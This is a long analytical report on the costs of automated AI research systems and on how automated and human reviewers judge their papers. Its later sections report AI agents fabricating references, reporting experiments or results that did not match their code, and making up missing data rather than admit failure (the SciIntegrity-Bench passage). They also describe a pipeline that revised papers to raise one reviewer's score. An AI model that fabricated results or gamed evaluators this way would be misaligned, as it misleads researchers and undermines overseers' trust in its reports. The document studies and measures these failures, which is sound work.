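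By OpenAI's own estimate, GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models in several evaluations, despite its higher price per token, because it needed far fewer output tokens. None of those tasks was a full research paper, but the estimate is still a good reason to compare the cost of finished work instead of the price per token.

### What a cost report should state

Most published figures leave out at least some of what another team would need to check or update them. A comparable report would state:

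- The exact models, the date, and the prices for fresh input, cached input, cache storage and output. It should also mention any special rate, since Anthropic's fast mode doubles the input and output prices of Claude Fable 5.2.
- Separate token counts for each of those categories. With these, a reader can recalculate the cost when prices change.
- Whether the counts come from the provider's records or from an estimate, and whether they include subagents and hidden reasoning.
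- The list-price value of the tokens as well as the amount paid, if the team used a subscription.
- The settings that determine how long a run lasts, such as the number of experiments and rounds of revision.
- The number of runs and how much their costs varied. One run may cost twice as much as another with the same settings.
- The number of attempts and finished papers that the total covers.
- Costs other than tokens, such as processors, people's time and tool fees. OpenAI, for example, charges $10 per 1,000 web searches.

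## Adding experiments and comparing later systems

A manuscript cost 31 cents with Prompt-to-Paper and $8.10 with Spark-to-Paper. FARS, a pipeline from the company Analemma, spent about $1,120 per paper, more than 3,000 times as much as Prompt-to-Paper. FARS used far more tokens, but most of the money probably went to the processors that ran its experiments. Other published figures mostly fall between these extremes. They vary with the size of the experiments, the model, the number of attempts and which costs the builders counted.

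### Two systems with small experiments

A person gives Agent Laboratory a research idea. Agents with roles such as PhD student and professor then search the literature, plan and run experiments, and write a report. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) gives the average cost of each phase with three OpenAI models.

| Model | Data preparation | Experiments | Writing | Other phases | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
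| GPT-4o | $0.09 | $0.18 | $1.73 | $0.33 | $2.33 | 19 minutes |
| o1-mini | $3.03 | $1.05 | $2.58 | $0.85 | $7.51 | 60 minutes |
| o1-preview | $0.30 | $2.59 | $9.58 | $0.65 | $13.10 | 103 minutes |

With GPT-4o and o1-preview, about three quarters of the money went on writing. Experiments took between 36% and 65% of the running time but accounted for only 8% to 20% of the cost, because these costs cover tokens but not processors. Including processors wouldn't change these costs much. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, rents for about $2 an hour, close to the 2026 median on-demand price reported in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026). Running one throughout the experiment phase would add 23 cents with GPT-4o and $2.24 with o1-preview.

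*Agent Laboratory* describes The AI Scientist as 6.4 times as expensive, using the $15 headline figure, which includes the cost of ideas that failed. Per idea, The AI Scientist cost just under $6 with GPT-4o, about 2.5 times the cost of one Agent Laboratory run. The outputs also differ, because Agent Laboratory's reports are meant to help a researcher who will then scale up the experiment and write the real paper.

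The figures for AI-Supervisor are less solid. This system builds a knowledge graph from the literature (a linked record of methods, results and open problems), looks for gaps, develops a method to fill one and writes the paper. *AI-Supervisor* (Long, 2026) puts the cost of a full run at $8 to $16 with Qwen-72B, an open-weight model, and at $50 to $100 with GPT-4o or Claude. The lower range is the sum of estimates for 150 to 225 API calls. Building the graph from 20 papers costs the most, at $3 to $5, while evaluation, writing and review together cost $1 to $2.

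Long's experiments cost about $80 in total, but they tested parts of the system, such as its ability to find gaps, so they don't confirm the price of a finished paper. Long lists no GPU requirement, although the design involves reproducing five published methods and testing the new one with three random seeds, which would need a GPU in many areas of machine learning. The "~$0" figure for running a model locally excludes hardware and electricity.

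### How FARS works

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with separate stages for ideas, planning, experiments and writing. Many projects run at once and share a cluster of 160 Nvidia GPUs.

Analemma gave the system nine starting topics, including continual learning and memory in AI agents, and let it explore others. Of its 166 papers, 94 were on other topics. For each project, a lead agent reads papers and public code and drafts a proposal, with help from an agent that summarises papers and another that argues against weak ideas. An evaluating agent then accepts the proposal, rejects it or sends it back for revision. Every proposal tests a single hypothesis. It must fit a fixed computing budget and need no human annotators, which limits the project's cost before it starts.

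The planning stage turns the proposal into a list of experiments, each divided into steps. Tang and colleagues added this stage because agents that receive a whole study at once tend to rush through it and declare it finished too early. The list begins with software setup, followed by existing methods for comparison and the main tests. The system then checks whether the results support the hypothesis and runs further analysis only if they do.

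For each experiment, one agent writes a plan and another reviews it until it is good enough to run. The repeated reviews use extra tokens, but other parts of the design save money. Common software, models and datasets are already on the cluster, so agents don't spend hours installing them. The system releases GPUs when a job ends and saves each finished result, so a crash doesn't force it to restart the project.

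The writing stage links every claim to a result before drafting begins, then checks the numbers, citations and figures in the draft. The papers are short by design, and the system can write up a failed hypothesis as a negative result. Including negative results keeps down the cost per completed paper, because discarding them would spread the same spending over fewer papers.

### Testing the FARS bill

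Tang and colleagues report that the 166 papers took 417 hours, 21.6 billion tokens and about $186,000. They say the dollar total includes token costs and GPU cluster fees, but they don't break it down. Pricing the two parts separately shows whether the total is plausible.

*ReproBridge* (2026) records both token use and API charges for agents that reproduce published machine-learning papers, which is similar to the work FARS does. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2.24 billion tokens cost $392, or 17.5 cents per million. With Claude Opus 5, 3.01 billion tokens cost $3,480, or $1.16 per million. These averages are low because many of the tokens were cached input. At the same rates, FARS's tokens would cost between $3,800 and $25,000.

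If tokens were the only cost, they would have to average $8.61 per million to reach $186,000. That is more than seven times the Opus 5 average and well above the $5 per million that Anthropic charges for fresh input to that model. The total must therefore include another large cost, as Tang and colleagues say.

If all 160 GPUs were in use for all 417 hours, the deployment used 66,720 GPU-hours. The table shows their cost at several rates, with the low and high estimates for tokens added. The highest rate is $6.88 an hour, which Amazon's cloud service charged for an H100 in September 2026, according to *AIProver* (2026).

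| Price per GPU-hour | Processors alone | With tokens at $0.175 per million | With tokens at $1.16 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $133,000 | $137,000 | $158,000 |
| $2.50 | $167,000 | $171,000 | $192,000 |
| $3.00 | $200,000 | $204,000 | $225,000 |
| $6.88 | $459,000 | $463,000 | $484,000 |

The reported total is consistent with a price of $2.41 to $2.73 per GPU-hour, which is plausible for a large cluster. Under these assumptions, GPUs account for 87% to 98% of the total.

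The split could be less extreme, because FARS's experiments also send text to language models, for example to grade answers or create training data, and these calls may benefit less from caching. If tokens averaged $3 per million, they would cost about $65,000, or 35% of the total. The GPU price is also uncertain, because some GPUs may have been idle. If Analemma paid for only half of the possible GPU-hours, the same spending would imply a price of about $5 per GPU-hour. GPUs would still cost more than tokens unless tokens averaged more than about $4.30 per million.

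### Why FARS has two prices

Many descriptions of FARS use earlier figures. Kong and colleagues report 100 papers, 228 hours and 11.4 billion tokens. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* lists a cost of $1,040 per paper, which comes to $104,000 for those 100 papers. The later total covers the same deployment over a longer period, so subtracting the earlier figures from it gives the cost of the next 66 papers.

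| | First 100 papers | Next 66 papers | All 166 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 228 hours | 189 hours | 417 hours |
| Tokens | 11.4 billion | 10.2 billion | 21.6 billion |
| Total cost | $104,000 | $82,000 | $186,000 |
| Cost per paper | $1,040 | $1,242 | $1,120 |
| Tokens per paper | 114 million | 155 million | 130 million |
| GPU-hours per paper, at most | 365 | 458 | 402 |
| Cost per hour of running time | $456 | $434 | $446 |

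The later papers cost 19% more each, mainly because FARS finished fewer of them per hour while its hourly spending hardly changed. A cluster with a roughly constant hourly cost would produce this pattern, but so would steady token use, and FARS's hourly token use was also fairly steady.

FARS finished 166 papers in 417 hours, an average of one every 2.5 hours. A single study can take hours or even days, but FARS keeps up this pace by working on many at once.

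### How the balance shifts towards processors

*NanoResearch* (2026), which also counted processor costs, reported much cheaper runs than FARS. It tested three automated research systems and priced GPU time at $2 an hour. The 2025 version of The AI Scientist used 750,000 tokens and 1.15 GPU-hours per topic. The tokens cost $3.75 and the GPU time cost $2.29, or 38% of the $6.04 total.

A FARS paper used about 170 times as many tokens as The AI Scientist's small test run and up to 350 times as many GPU-hours. The test run's tokens averaged $5 per million, while long agent runs with a lot of cached input can average $1.16 or less. At the rates from *ReproBridge*, the tokens for a FARS paper would cost $23 to $150, only 6 to 40 times as much as those for the test run. GPU-hours have no similar discount for repetition, so processor costs grow almost in proportion to the amount of experimentation.

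*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026), another computing-heavy project, used agents to study copper–zinc alloys, which serve as catalysts for making methanol. The agents ran quantum-mechanical simulations to find out how molecules on the surface affect which metal collects there. The project used about 970 GPU-hours over several weeks and produced one manuscript. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about $1,940.

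Fei and colleagues estimate that language models cost tens of dollars at most, which is probably too low. They kept no central record of tokens, paid partly through subscriptions, and based the estimate on calls for tasks such as auditing, discussion and writing. The main research agent also took about 10,000 turns. If each turn reread 100,000 cached tokens at 50 cents per million, the current rate for Claude Opus 5, they would cost $500 in total. Processors would still account for about four fifths of the total cost.

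A few large experiments can account for most of a project's cost. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project on neural network design that used about 2,400 GPU-hours and, by a rough estimate, tens of millions of tokens. A typical run took only two and a half hours, but large tests on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, used most of the GPU time. At $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost $4,800, while 50 million tokens would cost $250 even at $5 per million.

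Tokens can still account for a large share of a bigger project's cost. In the month-long virtual cell campaign, people and agents worked on models that simulate cells and competed on a public leaderboard. The campaign cost $7,703, including $4,040 for 2,020 GPU-hours and $3,338 for DeepSeek tokens. The tokens were very cheap, but they made up 43% of the total because the project used about 88 billion of them, four times as many as FARS.

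*AppliedScientist* (2026) reports that revising a paper cost $65, mostly for tokens, even though the work included about nine GPU-hours of experiments. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used no local GPUs, yet one of their formalized papers used 2.78 billion tokens, worth $2,481 at list price. That is about 21 times as many tokens as an average FARS paper used.

### The published bills side by side

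Systems that run no experiments are among the cheapest. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) reports $0.75 for processing the literature and $0.50 to $0.89 for writing a survey paper. *AISSISTANT* (2025) reports a maximum cost of $0.90 for review and perspective papers with OpenAI's o1.

The table compares these with the other systems, in rough order of cost. A dash marks an unavailable figure. The MatHarness cost is based on a processor price of $2 an hour, because Fei and colleagues give no dollar total.

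| System | Year | Cost | Tokens | GPU-hours | Running time | Output | What the cost includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Paper | 2026 | $0.31 | 1.8 million | — | 1.7 to 3.2 hours | Bioinformatics manuscript | Tokens, estimated |
| AISSISTANT, with o1 | 2025 | Up to $0.90 | — | — | — | Review or perspective paper | Tokens |
| SurveyAgent-HKA | 2026 | $1.25 to $1.64 | 2.7 million for writing | — | 16 minutes, plus data processing | Survey paper | Tokens |
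| NanoResearch, third round | 2026 | $1.43 | 73,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 hours | Research on one topic | Tokens and processors |
| Agent Laboratory, with GPT-4o | 2025 | $2.33 | — | — | 19 minutes | Report on a person's idea | Tokens |
| EvoScientist | 2026 test | $2.94 | 428,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 hours | Research on one topic | Tokens and processors |
| The AI Scientist, 2025 version, small test | 2026 test | $6.04 | 750,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 hours | Research on one topic | Tokens and processors |
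| Spark-to-Paper | 2026 | $8.10 | 11.9 million | — | 3.2 hours | Manuscript | Tokens |
| AI-Supervisor, with Qwen-72B | 2026 | $8 to $16 | — | — | — | Paper | Tokens, estimated |
| The AI Scientist, 2024 version, with Sonnet | 2024 | $9.04 | — | 3.5 | 12 hours for about 50 ideas | Paper | Tokens, with failed ideas |
| Agent Laboratory, with o1-preview | 2025 | $13.10 | — | — | 1.7 hours | Report on a person's idea | Tokens |
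| The AI Scientist, 2025 version | 2025 | $22 to $30 | — | Up to 57 | Up to 15 hours | One run, which may fail | Tokens, second-hand figure |
| AI-Supervisor, with GPT-4o or Claude | 2026 | $50 to $100 | — | — | — | Paper | Tokens, estimated |
| FARS, all 166 papers | 2026 | $1,120 | 130 million | Up to 402 | One paper every 2.5 hours | Short paper | Tokens and processors |
| MatHarness | 2026 | About $1,940 | — | 970 | Several weeks | Materials science paper | Processors only |

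Google's ScientistTwo isn't in the table because there appears to be no published cost for it.

### Why the prices are so far apart

The gap between Prompt-to-Paper and FARS comes from both tokens and processors. FARS used 72 times as many tokens per paper, and each token probably cost more. Its estimated token cost of $23 to $150 is 70 to 490 times Prompt-to-Paper's entire bill. Processors account for the remaining $970 to $1,100. Prompt-to-Paper's bill seems to omit a few hours of computer time, but adding that cost would close little of the gap.

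The choice of model can change the price of the same work by a factor of hundreds. In *AISSISTANT*, the review papers that cost up to 90 cents with o1 cost less than half a cent with GPT-4o-mini, a ratio of about 240. A higher price doesn't necessarily buy better work. In *ASI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 40.86% at $684 per run, and Claude Opus 5 scored 40.70% at $2,728.

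Prices also depend on how many attempts the total covers. The 970 GPU-hours behind the alloy paper covered 191 simulation runs, including restarts and tests of the settings, but only 58 of those runs supplied the main reported results. The FARS average divides the spending of a whole deployment by the number of papers it finished, while the Agent Laboratory figure is an average for a single pass through the workflow. DeepScientist is an extreme case, with more than a thousand experimental tests on three research tasks.

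The same software can cost very different amounts to run. *NanoResearch* reports API charges for the 2025 version of The AI Scientist that were far below the usual estimate of $22 to $30 per run, probably because the test used a much smaller search.

Some prices leave out earlier work that made the run cheaper. NanoResearch saves skills and memories from each round and reuses them in the next. Its cost per topic fell from $4.16 in the first round to $2.54 in the second and $1.43 in the third. A new user would start at the first-round price. People can also lower the cost by working out some of the method themselves. Agents in *ASI-Bench* used 25% to 30% more tokens when they had to work out the method on their own than when people gave them the full procedure.

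Finally, the cost depends on how good the result has to be. The first $1,220 spent on the virtual cell campaign produced 56% of the total improvement in its score, at $170 for each hundredth of a point. After that, each hundredth cost $1,080. A team that used the same software but stopped at $1,220 could report about a sixth of the full $7,703 cost, though its result would be weaker.

### What laboratory research would add

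All of these systems do research that can run entirely on computers. The alloy study is about a physical material, but its evidence comes from simulations. Testing its claims in a laboratory would require samples, instruments, staff and safety measures, which the costs above don't include. FARS's rules even exclude AI experiments that need people to label data, so its price includes no payments to annotators or study participants.

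Zeng and colleagues cite a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments in cancer biology. Replicating a paper cost an average of $52,574 and took 197 weeks. The original data were public for only four of the experiments, and none of the published descriptions had enough detail to repeat the work. These figures cover replication in one field, so they don't give a general price for a laboratory paper. Still, an AI bill as large as FARS's would add only about 2% to the cost of such a study.

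Laboratory work also makes mistakes more expensive. When code crashes, an agent can usually fix it and try again for a few cents or dollars. A failed experiment with living cells may use up materials and weeks of staff time, and an agent can't speed up the cells' growth by using more tokens.

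## Judging the papers with automated reviewers and code checks

Calculating a cost per passing paper requires deciding which papers pass. Pipelines can finish papers faster than people can read them carefully. FARS, for example, averaged one every two and a half hours. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers to review FARS's papers, but most teams rely on language models, which cost far less than a researcher's time.

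### How a model reviews a manuscript

Most automated reviewers read the manuscript but not its code or data. Sakana's reviewer, one of these, cost 25 to 50 cents per review in 2024. It produces five reviews, each with an overall score and marks for soundness, presentation and contribution. The model then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept the paper.

*ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate reviewer from Google that costs about $1.20 and takes about ten minutes per review. One agent summarises the paper's claims, method and evidence. Others search for related work from before the submission date, write a short history of the field and look for competing methods the paper should have tested against. Another group of agents asks sceptical questions about the paper and answers them, and a final agent writes the review. Goyal and colleagues designed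 ScholarPeer to give authors feedback and help human reviewers, and they prioritised useful criticism over predicting acceptance. Other teams have since used its scores as a pass mark.

At these prices, reviewing adds little to the cost of most pipelines. A ScholarPeer review costs about 0.1% as much as a FARS paper, though it costs about four times as much as a Prompt-to-Paper manuscript.

### Testing Sakana's reviewer against real decisions

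Yamada and colleagues tested their reviewer on ICLR papers whose acceptance decisions were public. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 50%. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same submissions.

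| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Sakana's reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Sakana's reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 result is the fairer test because the model couldn't have seen those papers or decisions in training. It equals the human figure, but that is a modest standard. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes that one committee in the NeurIPS experiment rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

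Human reviewers and Sakana's reviewer have similar balanced accuracies but make nearly opposite errors. People turned down many papers that the other committee accepted, while Sakana's reviewer accepted about half of those that the conference rejected. Wrong acceptances are the bigger problem for a cost estimate because they make passing papers look cheaper than they are. The invented pipeline spends $1,000 on 100 manuscripts, of which five are good enough. With the 2025 error rates, the reviewer would pass about four of the five good papers and 49 of the 95 weak ones. Dividing $1,000 by those 53 papers gives about $19 per passing paper, but the true cost is $200 per good paper.

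The distortion may be smaller in practice, because the rejected papers in the test were submissions to a leading conference, and many AI-generated papers are probably easier to reject. Sakana's newer reviewer gave none of the 269 papers from the template-based system a score of 6.

Scores also depend on which model does the reviewing. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models each reviewed the same five AI-written papers twice. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 and rated all five good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1 and rated them good enough in only three of its ten reviews. Averaging reviews from several models helps less than averaging reviews from several people, because models tend to raise the same points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured an overlap of 21.0% between the points raised by two AI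 reviewers, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

### ResearchArena: 117 papers for about $1,000

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* tests the quality of papers that coding agents produce with very little help. Its Cornell team built ResearchArena, a simple setup that gives an agent a topic and short written guidelines, then leaves it to find an idea, run experiments, and write and revise the paper. The team tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. The whole exercise cost about $1,000, or $9 a paper. The study dates from May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

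The team first sent every paper to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript and scores it on the ICLR scale. For comparison, they submitted 102 FARS papers and 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. The tool gives a score but no decision, so the team read each review and judged whether it amounted to an acceptance.

| Papers | Number | Average Stanford score | Reviews that amount to acceptance |
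|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| ICLR 2025, weighted to match all submissions | 200 | 5.42 | 60% |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% |

By average score, Claude Code's papers were as good as the typical human submission and better than those from FARS, at less than a hundredth of the price. The Cornell team distrust this result because the tool barely separates good human papers from bad ones. Its average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differ by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers' averages for the same two groups, 6.54 and 5.02, differ by 1.52.

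Claude Code's lead of 0.03 points over the average submission is meaningless on such a compressed scale. Individual Claude Code papers typically differed from their average by about 0.7. The wording of the reviews was also harsher than the scores. Only 41% of the reviews of Claude Code's papers amounted to acceptance, compared with 52% for the human papers that ICLR had rejected.

*AppliedScientist* reports better results for the Stanford tool. The tool's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings and matched the conference's decision 71.1% of the time. But agreement rates depend on the mix of accepted and rejected papers. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, a reviewer that rejected everything would agree with 68% of decisions.

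### What the code and logs showed

The Cornell team then ran an artifact-aware review, in which the reviewer can check a paper against its code, logs and result files. All three agents reviewed every paper, for a total of 351 reviews. Their instructions were to compare each number in the paper's tables with the saved results, confirm that the code did what the paper described and look up the references online. Two members of the team also examined every paper and its files by hand.

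| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford score | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Artifact-aware score | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small to support the paper | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Average running time | 13.0 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.1 hours |

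Some of these errors are worse than others. A mismatch can be an invented result or a setting that differs between the text and the code. The count of fake references includes real papers cited with the wrong authors or other incorrect details.

The agents failed in different ways. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but spent the least time running them, and it sometimes reported comparisons it had never run. Codex was the most reliable, partly because it attempted less. It often presented its work as a pilot study, so its claims matched its results, but the evidence was limited. Claude Code ran the most thorough experiments, but nearly a third of its papers did not match their own files.

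The drop in scores is harder to interpret than the error counts. The artifact-aware review changed the reviewers as well as the material they saw, and its scores have no human benchmark because the human papers had only Stanford scores. The three reviewing agents also differed widely in strictness, with average scores of 2.9 from Codex, 4.0 from Claude Code and 5.7 from Kimi Code. Codex and Claude Code each rated their own papers highest, but Kimi Code rated its own lowest.

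No paper averaged close to 8, the score the instructions defined as an acceptance. The best averaged exactly 6, which meant a call for revision. After inspecting the papers itself, the Cornell team concluded that none of the 117 met the standard of a top conference.

The same $1,000 therefore gives very different prices, depending on the bar:

| Bar | Papers that meet it | Cost per passing paper |
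|---|---|---|
| Finished manuscript | 117 | $9 |
| Results and settings match the files | 73 | $14 |
| Stanford review amounts to acceptance | 23 | $43 |
| Stanford score of 6 or more | 12 | $83 |
| Average artifact-aware score of 6 or more | 1 | $1,000 |
| Top conference, in the team's judgement | 0 | No price |

FARS looks much worse on the same tests. Its papers cost $1,040 each, which works out to about $4,800 per favourable Stanford review, and only one of the 102 papers scored 6 or more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FARS, which writes short papers on single hypotheses and doesn't aim for the usual conference format.

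Pressure to finish may explain some of the fabrication. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gives agents tasks that they can't complete honestly, so the right response is to admit failure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that seven leading models failed the test 34.2% of the time. When a study's data were missing, all seven made up data, and some didn't disclose it. Without the instruction to finish, the models were more open about this but still made up the data.

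### ScientistTwo and its scores

Google's ScientistTwo, published in September 2026, produced much stronger results. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cost of $3,765 per paper for tokens and virtual machines, more than three times the cost of a FARS paper. A run takes about two and a half days.

ScientistTwo starts from a published problem that already has a good solution and working code. It lists the weaknesses of the existing method, proposes ways to fix them and tests each idea on a small part of the benchmark before running all of it. When an idea beats the published result, the system removes parts of the new method to see which ones matter, then writes the paper. ScholarPeer reviews the draft, and ScientistTwo runs new experiments to answer the criticism.

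Nam and colleagues took 107 problems from papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), three leading conferences. ScientistTwo improved on the published result for 86 of them. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull the average up.

They then compared the 86 new papers with the human papers that the problems came from. The ICML papers were spotlights, which the conference chose as especially strong. The totals for human papers are weighted averages of the three groups.

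| Source of the problems | Authors | Papers | ScholarPeer score | Stanford score | Stanford acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Human | 5 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 60% |
| | ScientistTwo | 4 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 75% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Human | 38 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 76% |
| | ScientistTwo | 33 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 76% |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | Human | 64 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 97% |
| | ScientistTwo | 49 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 69% |
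| All | Human | 107 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 88% |
| | ScientistTwo | 86 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 72% |

ScholarPeer rates ScientistTwo's papers above accepted ones in every group, but ScientistTwo had revised them to raise their ScholarPeer scores. The Stanford tool's scores are better evidence because it wasn't used in development. It rates ScientistTwo's papers clearly below accepted ones on the ICML problems, which make up more than half of the total. The claim that they outscore accepted papers is true only for the ICLR and NeurIPS problems, where they lead by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a scale that separates good papers from bad ones poorly. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet reach spotlight level.

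The revision rounds show that raising a reviewer's score is not the same as improving a paper. On the 49 ICML problems, two rounds of review raised the average ScholarPeer score from 5.2 to 7.6, while the Stanford score rose from 5.6 to 5.8 after the first round and fell to 5.7 after the second. Stanford acceptances rose from 49% to 73.5% in the first round, so that round seems to have fixed problems that both tools could detect. In the second round, Stanford acceptances fell to 69.4%, while ScholarPeer acceptances kept rising.

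Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human-written papers and rated the two groups equal overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of benchmarks but slightly preferred the methods in the human-written papers.

### Checking whether the papers match their code

Nam and colleagues also audited 49 papers with four checks that *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced for an earlier Google system. The audit reruns the code to see whether it reproduces the reported score, looks for code that breaks the task's rules, searches academic databases for each reference, and compares the paper's description of its method with the code.

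| System | Scores that reproduce | Papers that break task rules | Fake references | Methods that match the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2025 version | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
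| ScientistTwo, before repairs | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 19 of 1,840 | 39 of 50 |
| ScientistTwo, after repairs | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 1,814 | 49 of 49 |

The results for the first five systems come from Meng and colleagues, who gave each system the same five problems in computer systems design. ScientistTwo worked on different problems, so its rows aren't directly comparable. The AI Scientist was at a disadvantage because it was designed for training neural networks, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on task rules or method descriptions.

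Its failure to reproduce scores is a fairer criticism. In four of the seven failures, the model that wrote the paper had seen results from several versions of the code and reported a number from the wrong one. In one case, the final code scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39. A reviewer that reads only the manuscript cannot catch such an error. When Meng and colleagues ran ScholarPeer on the same papers, every system scored highest on clarity (2.5 to 3.1 out of 4) and low on soundness (1.1 to 2.3).

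ScientistTwo's audit came back clean partly because the system looks for the same errors as the audit and repairs them first, for instance by rewriting the method section to match the code. Before these final checks, 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from the code. The repairs do make the papers more accurate. The same Google group developed the pipeline, the audit and ScholarPeer.

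The four checks don't catch every mistake. For example, a score can reproduce perfectly even if the model saw the test data during training. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gives a language model the paper, code and logs and asks it to look for this kind of leak, as well as for metrics that make the result look better than it is. Such audits depend on good records. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), auditing agents were less accurate on logs from other systems than on those from DiscoveryAgent, which saves its work in a form that suits auditing. The drop was larger with the Terra and Luna models, so audits that use cheaper models may miss more.

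ResearchArena's agents chose their own research questions and the Cornell team counted every paper, so the study shows how often cheap, lightly guided agents produce work that others can trust. ScientistTwo started with a known problem, existing code and a much larger budget, and only its successes became papers. Its results show that an automated system can often beat a published benchmark score and report the work consistently, but they are weaker evidence about whether it could choose a worthwhile problem. In both studies, the acceptance rates come from automated reviews, not from a conference.

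### Does more spending buy better papers?

Across systems, a paper's cost is a poor predictor of its quality. Claude Code's papers in ResearchArena outscored those from FARS by 0.39 points, at less than 1% of the cost. ScientistTwo's papers cost about 400 times as much as ResearchArena's and scored a quarter of a point above Claude Code's on the Stanford tool. Because these systems use different models and start from different material, tests that change the budget within one system are more informative about the effect of spending.

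The AI Scientist's scores rose with the number of experiments per paper, a correlation Yamada and colleagues call strong, and with newer language models. But the sample was small, with six papers at each setting, and the scores came from Sakana's own reviewer. That reviewer reads only the manuscript, so it can score a paper higher for reporting more experiments even if the experiments were unsound.

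Faster hardware didn't raise scores in ResearchArena. The Cornell team had Codex repeat the eight GPU topics on Nvidia H100s instead of the slower A6000, writing three new papers on each. The average artifact-aware score fell from 4.5 to 4.26. Scores rose on three topics, stayed the same on one and fell on four. With only 24 new papers, the drop may be due to chance. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper, so it may have had little use for the extra speed. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from running more or better experiments, and the team tested only one agent.

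Another way to spend more is to write several papers on the same problem and keep the best, which raises the score without making a typical paper any better. ScientistOne's 15 papers averaged 4.5 on ScholarPeer, but the best of three attempts at each problem averaged 6.6, for triple the budget. The three attempts at one problem scored 1, 3 and 8.

*AppliedScientist* put 30 human-written ICLR papers, 25 rejected and five borderline, through five rounds of review, new experiments and rewriting, at about $65 per paper. The average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53 with its own reviewer and from 5.50 to 6.15 with the Stanford tool. The number of papers with a Stanford score of at least 6 rose from three to 19, at a cost of about $120 for each additional paper.

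These gains count each paper's highest-scoring revision, which overstates the improvement because the scores are noisy. *AppliedScientist* gives the full score history of ten randomly chosen papers. Their average score rose from 5.3 to 6.6 at the best revision, but only to 5.8 at the last one. One paper scored 7, 4 and 7 in its final three rounds. Some of the improvement still appears to be real, since papers gained much less when the system had the same tools and number of rounds but no reviewer's comments.

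Revision also fixes problems with execution far better than problems with the idea itself. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only two of 18 in the idea. The reviewer cited earlier work for 14 of the 17 objections to the idea that remained at the end, and a manual check confirmed that the cited papers existed and supported the criticism. In a separate sample of 500 rejected ICLR papers, a language model attributed 48% of rejections to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both. If that is right, about half of rejected papers have a problem with the idea that another $65 of experiments and rewriting would seldom solve.

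## Judging the papers against human reviewers and human-written work

A paper can report its code and data accurately and still contribute little. Automated reviewers don't judge contribution reliably, so a few teams have asked human experts to review AI-written papers or compared the papers with human research on similar subjects.

### The ICLR workshop trial

At ICLR 2025, Yamada and colleagues ran the best-known test of a pipeline with human reviewers. They submitted three papers from the template-free AI Scientist to the workshop on negative results, with the agreement of the conference's leadership and approval from a university ethics board. The workshop's reviewers assessed 43 papers in all. They knew that some were AI-generated, but not which ones.

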